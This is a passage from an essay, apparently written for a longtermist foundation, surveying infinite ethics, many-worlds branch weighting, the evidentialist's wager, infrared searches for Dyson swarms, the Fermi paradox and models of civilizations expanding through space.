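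| Worry slightly less about extinction | Our choices correlate with those of aliens who would use the space | Only if we already value what aliens want |
| Make AI, even misaligned AI, cooperative | Our choices correlate with aliens', and cooperative AI benefits them | Partly, because it could prevent conflict |
| Keep promises to early AIs | Other civilizations' promises make AIs there more willing to trade | Yes, because deals depend on trust |
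| Choose a misaligned AI's values to suit distant AIs | Our choices correlate with AIs', and we can tell what they value | No |
| Influence how AI reasons about decisions now | Early training has lasting effects on its decision theory | Yes for careful reasoning, no for building in ECL |

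## Effects across infinite and branching worlds

A larger world can strengthen the case for ECL because it contains more agents to cooperate with. But in an infinite world, the sums behind this argument may be undefined, as may the sums that longtermists use. Bostrom described the basic problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011).

If each planet in an endless row has one unit of good on it, the total is infinite. The total stays infinite whether someone doubles the good on ten planets or destroys a million planets, so anyone who ranks acts by the total value of the resulting world has no reason to prefer one of these acts to the other. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. He thinks that unless philosophers can solve it, they must reject theories that rank acts by adding up value.

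If some of the planets are bad, their values may have no total. Suppose infinitely many planets are worth +2 and infinitely many are worth −1. Counting one bad planet for every good one gives a running total that rises forever. Counting three bad planets for every good one makes it fall forever, and counting two keeps it moving between 0 and 2. All three methods eventually count every planet, so the result depends on the order of counting.

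### Counting only the difference an act makes

Carlsmith, in *On infinite ethics*, isn't much worried by the paralysis itself, because we can look at how much value an act adds and ignore the total. Doubling 10 units of good spread across ten planets, for example, adds 10 units. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, similarly argue that under many ways of extending ordinary addition to infinite worlds, we can reason as if only the part of the universe we can affect existed, if that part is finite. The reachable universe appears to be finite, so the foundation can still compare pandemic prevention with AI safety.

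This doesn't help if the difference is itself infinite. We might one day create universes of infinite size, or build computers that can perform infinitely many operations. Tarsney and Wilkinson say that such possibilities, though improbable, create serious unsolved problems for longtermism.

Followers of EDT face infinite differences even without new physics. Suppose someone can spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family vacation, and the universe contains infinitely many people like her facing the same choice. If she donates, that is evidence that they all donate. EDT therefore treats her donation as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many vacations, and subtracting one infinity from the other gives no answer.

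### Principles that conflict

Two principles that seem obvious in a finite world contradict each other in an infinite one. According to the Pareto principle, one world is better than another if the same people exist in both and it is better for some of them and worse for none. According to neutrality, it doesn't matter who has which life, so two worlds are equally good if we can pair everyone in one with someone equally well off in the other, leaving nobody out.

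Carlsmith illustrates the conflict with an endless line of people. In the first world, persons 1, 5, 9 and so on have good lives, and everyone else's life has zero value. In the second, persons 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on have good lives, and everyone else's life again has zero value. The second world is better for persons 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for nobody, so by the Pareto principle it is better. But we can also pair the first person with a good life in one world with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on, and pair everyone else the same way, so by neutrality the worlds are equally good.

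Carlsmith's impression is that more philosophers give up neutrality. This also causes a problem. Imagine a world with one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, and suppose someone could raise everyone by 1. By the Pareto principle, that would be an improvement. Now consider another world with entirely different people, again one at each level. It looks exactly as good as the first world both before and after the improvement, but it can't be equal to both.

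The usual answer is that the third world can't be compared with the original or the improved one. But then someone could pay $1 for the improvement, swap the improved world for the third, and swap the third for the original. Neither swap seems irrational, yet she ends up with the original world and $1 less.

Askell (2018), in *Pareto principles in infinite ethics*, proves that such gaps are everywhere. She combines the Pareto principle with three other assumptions:

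- If one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- The populations of worlds can be rearranged, so that different people have the same pattern of lives.
- A comparison that holds between two worlds also holds between exact duplicates of them.

Anyone who accepts all four has to accept that infinite worlds are very often incomparable.

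### Comparing growing regions

Carlsmith tentatively prefers the repair called expansionism, which the philosophers Vallentyne and Kagan proposed in a 1997 paper. Expansionism compares two worlds by adding up the value in each within a region around some point in space and time, then growing that region evenly in all directions. One world is better if its sum eventually stays ahead of the other's by more than some fixed amount, whatever the starting point.

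In a row of planets that are worth either 1 or 0, the sums might look like this:

| Planets counted | Every fourth is good | The same, plus ten more good planets near the start | Every second is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,510 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 250,010 | 500,000 |

All three totals are infinite, but the second world stays 10 ahead of the first, and the third's lead keeps growing. A later version of the rule also covers some risky choices by using the expected value at each location. A coin toss that would make every planet worth either 2 or 0 then counts as 1 per planet, which is better than a guaranteed 0.9.

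Under expansionism, distance matters morally. Suppose infinitely many happy planets stand in a row and never interact. If someone moved them all an inch closer together, a large enough region would contain more of them than before, and the difference would grow without limit as the region expanded. Expansionism would therefore justify creating any finite number of miserable planets in exchange for the move, even though nobody on the happy planets would notice it.

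Expansionism can also favor a world that is worse for its people. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Alice lives in a room, then Bob, then Cindy, and so on forever. Each of them could have 100 happy years, or 1,000 years that are slightly less happy. Everyone has a better life in the second case, but the room contains less happiness at every moment. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, explains that no theory of this kind can hold both that a world is better if every region improves and that it is better if every person's life improves. He keeps the first principle and defends a version of expansionism, while Carlsmith thinks people matter more in this case.

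Rules that rely on how remote events are in time face a further difficulty. In relativity, that remoteness depends on who measures it, so such a rule may rank the same two worlds differently for different observers. Wilkinson calls this absurd in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, since one outcome is either better than another or it isn't. The rules therefore need further adapting.

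Expansionism also requires matching the locations in one world with those in another. There may be no sensible way to do this if one world has two dimensions and the other has four. Carlsmith thinks this will affect ordinary decisions, because even a small probability of such worlds can prevent us from comparing two risky options.

Another repair is to give each location a weight, with smaller weights for locations that take more information to describe. If the weights for an infinite row of rooms are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 1, and a row in which everyone has a welfare of 1 has a total of 1. But if the people in the first two rooms are at +1 and everyone else is at −1, the total is 3/4 − 1/4, or +1/2, so two happy people would outweigh infinitely many who are suffering.

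Longtermists usually argue that people's location in space and time doesn't affect how much they matter. Both repairs give up part of that claim. Carlsmith points out that expansionism doesn't imply that people count for less the further away they are, the view longtermists most need to deny. But someone who accepts expansionism can no longer say that location is morally irrelevant.

### When the world branches

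On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch. Each branch has a weight, called its measure, which equals the probability that physicists would ordinarily give its outcome. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the original.

Suppose a hospital can give a treatment that will certainly save two patients. Alternatively, it can toss a biased quantum coin and save ten patients if the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 10%, and none if it lands tails. The choice depends on how we count:

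| Way of counting | Certain treatment | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives in a single world | 2 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Branches weighted by measure | 2 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Average over branches, counted equally | 2 | (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 |
| All survivors in all branches | 2 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

Weighting branches by measure always gives the same expected value as a single world, because the weights equal the probabilities. The hospital should therefore choose the certain treatment in both cases. Counting branches or survivors instead reverses the choice.

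*Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* describes a stranger effect of counting survivors. When a measuring device either beeps or doesn't, the result is two worlds with the same people in them, and simply adding up their value doubles the total. Ten such measurements would turn 8 billion people into about 8 trillion, so someone measuring atoms would do far more good than any charity. If most lives were bad, they would do great harm instead. Under weighting, each of the two worlds counts for half as much, so the total value stays the same.

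*Ethics in Many Worlds* describes what would follow if we counted a benefit once for each branch in which it happens. If the number of branches grows exponentially, later benefits happen in many more of them, and it could be worth making enormous sacrifices now for small gains later. If the number doubled every day, for example, a benefit postponed by ten days would count 1,024 times. Someone who cared about the average across branches rather than the total would avoid this conclusion. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding gives reasons to doubt the claim that such effects should dominate our decisions even if we think many-worlds is unlikely.

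One reason to weight branches rather than counting them is that they have no definite number. The count depends on how finely we divide the possible histories, and no division is uniquely correct. But the combined weight of all branches in which the coin lands heads is well defined. The main objection to weighting is that people in a low-weight branch feel as much pain as anyone else, so it is unclear why their pain should count for less. Defenders can answer that nobody has a good explanation of why probabilities should guide choices in a single world, either.

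If weighting is right and the foundation cares about the sum of value, many-worlds gives it no new reason to prefer one project to another. Many-worlds could matter to someone who only wanted humanity to survive somewhere. She might already be almost sure that it will, since even a possibility with a very small weight happens in some branch.

### The evidentialist's wager

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist should often act on EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. If she is unsure which theory is right, they say, she should hedge by giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. More is at stake on EDT if other agents' choices correlate with hers.

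In one version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the boxes contain medicine for strangers. The clear box holds enough to save one life. The opaque box holds enough to save two, but only if the predictor expected the player to leave the clear box behind. On CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking the opaque box alone. On EDT, taking both saves one fewer, since taking the opaque box alone saves two lives and taking both saves one. Because the stakes are equal, an altruist with 95% credence in CDT and 5% in EDT would take both boxes.

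Now suppose that 1,000 altruists, including her, face the same problem with separate boxes, and that they all make the same choice. On CDT, her choice still makes a difference of one life, or 0.95 when weighted by her 95% credence in CDT. On EDT, it makes a difference of 1,000 lives, or 50 when weighted by her 5% credence in EDT. At these credences, EDT outweighs CDT whenever more than 19 altruists are involved.

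The argument requires altruism, because a selfish player wouldn't care what the others' boxes contain. It also depends on the strength of the correlation. If her choice made each of the other 999 only 1% more likely to do the same, the stakes on EDT would be about 11 lives. Weighted by her 5% credence in EDT, that is 0.55, less than the 0.95 for CDT, so CDT would win. With a million agents at the same 1%, the weighted stakes on EDT would be about 500, and EDT would win.

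A critic could object that the stakes on the two theories can't be compared this way. If we rescaled the theories so that each had the same amount at stake, the comparison would return to 0.05 against 0.95, however many agents there were. But both theories value the same outcomes and disagree only about how to use the link between acts and outcomes, so lives saved seem a more natural common unit here than when two moral theories disagree about what is valuable. A critic could also reject hedging when one theory is far less likely than the other. MacAskill and colleagues defend it for cases in which the two credences aren't very different, and it is doubtful that 5% and 95% meet that condition.

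Another reply is to give EDT no credence at all. *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* defends this reply with the case of XOR Blackmail. An excellent predictor writes to a homeowner asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million, or she will pay, but not both. Once she has the letter, paying is very good evidence that she has no termites, so a follower of EDT pays, even though paying has no effect on whether she has them.

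One commenter replied that this standard might leave every decision theory with no credence. The credence in EDT would also have to be very close to zero. With 1,000 perfectly correlated agents, EDT wins as long as the altruist gives it more than about 0.1% credence.

If the number of correlated agents is infinite, the wager favors EDT at any credence above zero, even one in a trillion, which makes it a case of fanaticism. An infinite universe may also contain infinitely many agents who do the opposite of what the decision-maker does, in which case there would be no net total. A rule like expansionism would let her compare how common the two kinds of agent are in larger and larger regions, but she would then face that rule's problems.

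### Reaching larger universes

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai (2018) asks whether people in our universe could affect universes with far more resources. He had already suggested that someone who wants to maximize total welfare, but is also drawn to other values, should in effect have made a deal with those values, giving up influence in this universe in return for influence in much larger ones.

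Wei Dai then considers the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a universe. If so, many universes probably contain simulations of ours, and some of them have much more computing power than ours does. Dai thinks we could probably leave some of these simulations. We might exploit a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might release us out of altruism.

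Tomasik argues that the chance we are in a simulation makes long-term work less valuable, because the simulation probably won't last. Wei Dai argues that it could make such work more valuable, because what lies outside the simulation may be far larger than the reachable universe. Nobody has evidence about how often simulated people get out, and trying to exploit the computer running the simulation could provoke the shutdown that Greene warns about.

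Even if Wei Dai is right, the foundation has little reason to start looking for an exit. Humanity couldn't use one if it were extinct, and a misaligned AI would use it for its own purposes, so preventing extinction and misalignment would still come first. He adds an emphasis on philosophical competence, since a civilization that made a philosophical mistake could miss most of what it might have achieved. Carlsmith would be nervous if someone quit a job in pandemic prevention to help humanity break out of a simulation. He would rather help humanity reach a wise and capable future, and leave decisions about infinities to the people who live then.

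## What astronomy shows about other civilizations

If other civilizations would settle the space that humanity leaves empty, human extinction would waste less of it. Astronomers can help find out whether any exist, and they have mostly looked for waste heat. However a civilization uses its energy, it must eventually release that energy as heat, so a search for waste heat can succeed even if no civilization wants to make contact. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilizations that surround their stars with solar collectors, which would warm up and glow in the infrared. Astronomers call such a structure a Dyson sphere, although it could be a swarm of separate satellites.

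### Searching other galaxies

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) sets out a case for looking at whole galaxies. Humanity would need about 10^17 times as many solar panels as it has now to enclose the Sun, but its most distant probes would have to go only a few thousand times farther than they have so far to reach the nearest star. A civilization would therefore probably travel between stars before it enclosed one, and it could then fill its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. If so, most galaxies should be either full or empty.

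Astronomers in the G-HAT project checked about 100,000 galaxies observed by WISE, a NASA infrared space telescope, for waste heat from civilizations. None turns more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty may turn more than 50% of it into such heat, but interstellar dust heated by stars glows at the same wavelengths and could explain the heat from all of them without a civilization.

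Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, treated all of a galaxy's mid-infrared light as possible waste heat, which sets an upper limit on how much a civilization there could be producing. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, instead used each galaxy's brightness in 24 wavelength bands to model its stars, dust and central black hole together with a possible Dyson swarm. When they added simulated swarms to the data, they could detect those that captured 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation.

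In 2016, the astronomer Brian Lacki searched for galaxies hidden behind a screen barely warmer than the afterglow of the Big Bang. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) covers radio transmitters that would use as much power as all the stars in a galaxy emit.

| Search | Sample | What the null result excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 galaxies | Any civilization in the sample that turns over 85% of its galaxy's starlight into mid-infrared heat |
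| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 galaxies | Swarms using 21% of a Milky Way's light in more than about 0.016% of nearby galaxies |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 galaxies | Swarms using 25% of the starlight in more than 2.6% of galaxies |
| Lacki's 2016 search | About 3 million galaxies | Completely enclosed, very cold galaxies |
| *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* | Counts of radio sources | Galaxy-scale transmitters in more than about one in a million moderately large galaxies |

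The limit from Huang and colleagues is weaker than it looks. If astronomers find no such swarm in *N* galaxies, they can be 95% confident that the true share of galaxies with one is below about 3/*N*, so 0.016% corresponds to about 18,600 galaxies. But that count includes only galaxies faint enough to rule out a swarm. A galaxy with one would have been too bright, so the method would have excluded it instead of counting it as a detection. Curtis and colleagues avoid this problem, but with a much smaller sample. All these searches would miss a civilization that enclosed only one typical star in a thousand.

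### Searching nearby stars

In the Milky Way, astronomers can look for swarms around single stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the team's earlier study of more than 100 million stars, *Project Hephaistos I* (2022). In the most favorable case, that study found that no more than about one star in 100,000 has a partial Dyson sphere. A galaxy of 100 billion stars could still contain up to about a million of them.

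They then looked for individual candidates among about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). WISE had detected about 320,000 of these at its two longest wavelengths, and 11,243 had roughly the brightness pattern expected of a star with a swarm. Removing stars in dusty nebulae, probable young stars and weak signals left 368. In 328 of those, the images showed another source overlapping the star. Seven candidates survived, all of them M dwarfs (small, dim, red stars), with extra infrared equal to 3% to 16% of the star's light.

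Other astronomers suspected that the extra infrared came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE's images are so blurred at these wavelengths that it can't separate two objects a few arcseconds apart. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared the position of the infrared light with that of each star and checked deeper images. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to look at two of the stars. Including three candidates that the project added later (H, I and J), the evidence now stands as follows:

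| Candidates | Evidence for a background source |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star |
| G | Radio observations show a galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |
| B, C | Significant contamination in archival data |
| A | A nearby radio source, which is suggestive |
| F, H, J | Marginal signs |
| I | None so far |

Candidate D had also looked clean in the archival data, so the lack of evidence against I doesn't count for much.

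Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies but thought they could explain only a few candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close enough to contaminate WISE's measurements, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars with long-wavelength detections, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues pointed out that some stars were among those 200,000 only because a galaxy behind them had supplied the infrared light. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases, though this is an overestimate because other checks would have caught some of them.

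The search doesn't show that the remaining stars have no swarms. A star rejected because of an overlapping source might have one as well.

### Why an empty sky may be unsurprising

The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked, "Where is everybody?" The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying the rate at which stars form by factors such as the share of suitable planets where life begins and how long a civilization can be detected. Because there are so many stars, even modest guesses tend to produce many civilizations, so our failure to detect any looks puzzling.

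In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord attribute the paradox to using a single best guess for each factor when estimating the number of civilizations. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and all we know is that each factor is between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance that the galaxy is empty is then about 4 in 10^44. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, and repeat this many times, the average is still 100 civilizations because a few galaxies are very crowded, but the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.

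"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" derives distributions for the factors in the Drake equation from published estimates and, separately, from its own reading of the science. The uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude and is greatest for how often life begins. After accounting for our failure to detect other civilizations, the paper puts the probability that we are alone at 53% to 99.6% for the Milky Way and 39% to 85% for the observable universe, depending on how much evidence that failure provides. The reachable universe is much smaller, so the chance that it contains nobody else now is at least as high as for the observable universe, although others could still evolve there later.

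The astronomers Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, get a similar result from only two rates (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). They assume a fixed number of places that a civilization could occupy. Civilizations appear in empty places at one rate and die out in occupied places at another. If λ is the first rate divided by the second, the fraction of places occupied eventually settles at

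*F* = λ / (1 + λ).

| λ | Fraction occupied |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1 million | 99.9999% |

The fraction is between 1% and 99% only if λ is between about 1/99 and 99, a range of four factors of ten. If λ could be anywhere from 10^-20 to 10^20, with each factor of ten equally likely, it has only a 10% chance of being in that range. Kipping and Lewis compare this to trying to dissolve an unknown compound in many beakers of water. We would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, since dissolving in about half would require very finely balanced conditions.

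"Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?" dismisses the case where civilizations occupy nearly every place they could, because astronomers see no others and Earth itself had none for most of its history. An optimist then needs λ, the ratio of the rate at which civilizations arise to the rate at which they die out, to be small enough to fit these facts but large enough for a survey of 1,000 to 10,000 stars to find one. Nothing we know rules out far smaller values of λ.

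The size of this problem depends on the range chosen for λ. If the range were 10^-4 to 10^4, the fraction would have a 50% chance of falling between 1% and 99%. Kipping and Lewis also don't count our own existence as evidence about λ, because we could only have found ourselves in a place with a civilization. A follower of SIA would disagree and give extra weight to larger values of λ, because they imply more observers like us.

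### Why intelligence came late on Earth

Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. The time evolution needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection to how long a star keeps a planet habitable, so the two probably differ greatly. If evolution usually needed much less time than the Sun allows, we should have appeared far earlier. Carter concluded that it usually needs much more, so most planets never produce intelligence and the few that do produce it late.

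In his model, evolution has to complete *n* "hard steps" in order, each of which takes far longer on average than the time available. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps are evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others, and the time left after the last one averages 1/(*n* + 1) of the total. If the total is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion are left, *n* is about four or five. If five steps take an average of 55 billion years each, about one planet in 13 million completes them all in time.

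In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They argue that intelligence came late because the Earth's surface became suitable for it late. Large animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of the planet's history the air held too little of it. Steps that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells, may have happened several times in lineages that later died out, or the first lineage to take such a step may have prevented others from taking it.

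If this alternative to Carter's model is right, our late arrival is weak evidence of how rare intelligence is, and intelligence could be far more common than his model implies. But the alternative explains only one planet's history, so it doesn't show that the steps to intelligence are easy. Other planets might rarely go through the changes that Earth did.

### Whether civilizations expand quietly

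Civilizations might also have spread without producing much waste heat. Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that once civilizations have AI-run industry that can maintain and extend itself away from their home planets, not all of them will refuse to send small probes to other stars, because the probes would be useful and take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours and could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years. The probes would carry archives, instruments and perhaps genomes as a safeguard against disaster at home. Ivliev expects them to be small, often dormant and sparing in their use of resources.

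He thinks no civilization with this kind of industry arose long ago within reach of us, because otherwise we would expect to find its probes. He doesn't conclude that the Milky Way is full of quiet civilizations. His inference from the lack of probes is weak, because he also says that artifact searches are underdeveloped and that a small inactive probe could be very hard to detect.

The claim that expansion would be quiet has even less support. Ivliev, an independent researcher, presents no new data and says he proposes no new mechanism. His case for quietness is mostly a list of reasons a careful civilization might want to be discreet. Elsewhere he argues that civilizations won't all refuse to expand, since they have different values and one exception is enough. The same argument counts against quietness, because if many civilizations expand, they all stay hidden only if every one leaves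 most of the starlight unused.

Curtis and colleagues cite later work by Lacki on a less extreme possibility, in which civilizations enclose only faint stars. These stars are much more numerous and longer-lived than bright ones but produce little of a galaxy's light, so a civilization could enclose most of its galaxy's stars without dimming the galaxy much. The galaxy would still have unusual colors.

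### Civilizations too far away to have been seen

Even a civilization that uses all the starlight it can get is invisible until its light reaches us. Half the galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are more than roughly 280 million light years away. If a civilization in one of those galaxies had begun enclosing its stars 200 million years ago, we would still see the galaxy as it was before.

Kipping and Lewis accept that the universe could be nearly full of civilizations even though our surroundings look empty. If civilizations rarely arise but quickly fill the space around them, a young civilization like ours could only have arisen in a region that no other had reached yet. They suggest testing this idea by searching galaxies much farther away.

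Existing surveys do not rule out many such civilizations. Griffith and colleagues checked only 100,000 of the 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe. If one galaxy in a million now has a civilization using nearly all its starlight, the reachable universe contains 20,000 of these civilizations. The sample would be expected to contain only 0.1 of them, even if we could see each galaxy as it is now, so finding none would not be surprising.

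## Models of civilizations that expand through space

Surveys can't yet show how many civilizations are spreading through space, so estimates come from models of how often such civilizations start and how fast they spread.

### What expansion would take

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization spread across many stars could use modest amounts of energy and resources to launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe. They think humanity could probably do the same in the foreseeable future.

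By a rough calculation, launching probes to other galaxies would take little energy compared with a star's output. A one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 1.4 × 10^19 joules, and probes at that speed could reach about 2.5 billion galaxies. The Sun's whole output, which Ord puts at 4 × 10^26 watts, could supply the energy to send one to each of them in about a minute and a half. If wasted energy and fuel for slowing down raised the energy needed a thousandfold, it would take a day. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, and at that rate it would take some 90 million years even without the thousandfold increase, so the main difficulty is capturing a star's output.

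One probe per galaxy is enough only if it can build copies of itself from local materials. It also has to still work after millions of years in intergalactic space and slow down when it arrives. Ord thinks this would require very impressive engineering, and that such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans.

Speed matters more than an early start. Ships that keep up a constant fraction of the speed of light get that fraction as far as light does, so the number of galaxies they can reach depends on the cube of their speed. At a tenth of light speed, it falls from 20 billion to 20 million. Ord finds that delay costs much less:

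| Delay before departure | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

These percentages are nearly the same for any speed above 2% of the speed of light. Spending a thousand years making sure that AI was aligned before anyone launched a ship would therefore reduce the number of galaxies now in reach by about one part in five million. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one part in five million. But this calculation leaves out rivals who might settle the same galaxies first.

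### Growing bubbles

In most models of such rivals, civilizations start expanding at random places and times and spread outwards in spheres, all at the same speed, until they meet. S. Jay Olson used this approach in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). He estimated the speed from the fact that we see no such spheres, and the rate at which they appear by assuming that humanity's present date is typical of when civilizations start to expand. He also had to specify how that rate changes over cosmic history, but his *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) reports that substantial changes to this assumption made little difference to the conclusions.

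Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, replaced that input with a simple power law. Their model has three parameters:

- The power, *n*. The chance that an expanding civilization has started in a given region by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*^*n*. The value of *n* depends mainly on the number of hard steps in Carter's model of how intelligence evolves. From the Earth's history, with adjustments for larger regions and for cosmic expansion, they take 3 to 12 as plausible and 6 as a cautious middle value.
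- The timescale, which determines how common expanding civilizations are. They set it by treating the present as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations start.
- The speed. Because the sky looks empty, they conclude that it is more than half the speed of light.

Humanity's date counts as evidence even if humanity never expands. Hanson and colleagues compare this to standing on an unfamiliar planet and estimating its gravity from how high you think you could jump, an estimate that is just as good if you never jump.

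The model also explains why humanity appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. If intelligence takes six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of completing them. Most intelligent life should then appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it would appear after today, unless the number of hard steps is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

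Hanson and colleagues argue that expanding civilizations will soon have taken all the space, so any civilization that arises in an empty region, as ours did, has to arise early. The usual alternative explanation for why we arose early is that planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable because of problems such as stellar flares. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life can only develop in much the way it did on Earth. For example, many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where most of these problems would hardly affect life.

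"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. It also estimates that a civilization from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

These estimates depend on different inputs. In the model, halving the expansion speed puts civilizations half as far apart and leaves each with an eighth as many galaxies, but it doesn't change the share of the universe they occupy or the time until they meet. The occupied share follows almost directly from the assumption that humanity's date is a typical starting date for an expanding civilization, because by such a date others have already taken a third to a half of all space. Anyone who doubts that humanity could ever expand, or that anyone else could,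 has no reason to accept that assumption.

### Kipping's simpler model

In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that nobody in the Milky Way had ever launched self-copying probes, because such probes could have crossed the galaxy many times over and would be here by now. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to other galaxies. He uses "infection" to mean anything that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and prevents observers like us from arising where it has been. He doesn't assume that an infection would be visible from a distance.

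His model also has three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy launches infections, the speed *u* at which they spread, and a start time before which there are none. A galaxy escapes only if it never launches an infection itself and no wave reaches it from elsewhere. Let *X*_self be the expected number of launches in the galaxy so far, and *X*_wave the expected number of launches elsewhere whose waves could have reached it. If launches happen at random and independently, the chance of escaping both is exp(−*X*_self − *X*_wave), so the occupied fraction of galaxies is

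*F* = 1 − exp(−*X*_self − *X*_wave).

*X*_self is λ multiplied by the time since the start. The other term adds up the volumes from which a wave could have arrived:

*X*_wave = λ*g* ∫ (4π/3) (*u* *D*(*t*))³ d*t*.

Here *g* is the number of galaxies per unit volume, *u* is a fraction of light speed, and *D*(*t*) is the distance light has traveled since time *t*, measured by where galaxies are today. The integral runs from the start time to the present.

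Suppose that waves move at a tenth of light speed and that launches begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Kipping's results imply that the average launch has by now swept over about 700,000 galaxies. With one launch per million galaxies, *X*_wave is therefore about 0.7, and the chance that a galaxy has escaped is e^−0.7, or about 50%. *X*_self is only one in a million, so it hardly matters. For the same speed and start time, the formula gives:

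| Launches so far | Galaxies occupied now |
|---|---|
| One per 10 million galaxies | 7% |
| One per million | 50% |
| One per 500,000 | 75% |
| One per 100,000 | 99.9% |

A wave ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume, so if waves move at close to the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies is enough to fill half the universe. The start time matters much less. The oldest known small rocky planets formed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old. Adding the 4.5 billion years that intelligence took on Earth gives a cautious start time of 7.3 billion years, and one launch per 240,000 galaxies is then enough to fill half the universe. Kipping thinks a start time of 4.5 billion years is more realistic, since it would be surprising if those planets were the first or if no species had ever evolved faster than we did.

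Launches would have to be as rare as one per million galaxies for most of the universe to remain empty. This figure is a threshold, not an estimate, because the model does not determine λ.

Kipping leaves hard steps out of his model because he doesn't want the argument to depend on a disputed premise. Mills and colleagues have challenged the idea that there were any hard steps, and Kipping thinks their criticism has reduced the impact of the model by Hanson and colleagues. He would rather start with the simplest possible model and let others add complications.

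This simplicity limits Kipping's model. It doesn't explain why humanity came early, and it can't predict when civilizations will meet, because he doesn't extend it to a future in which star formation declines and stars burn out. He also assumes that the launch rate is constant from the start time onwards. With *n* at 6, by contrast, less than 2% of the chance that a civilization has started in a region by today comes from the first half of cosmic history.

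Dropping the assumption of hard steps doesn't necessarily remove the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. Hanson and colleagues find that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, and small stars are as suitable as large ones, humanity is among the earliest 1% of civilizations however many hard steps there were. The puzzle disappears if only relatively short-lived planets can produce intelligence.

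### How the anthropic assumption changes the answer

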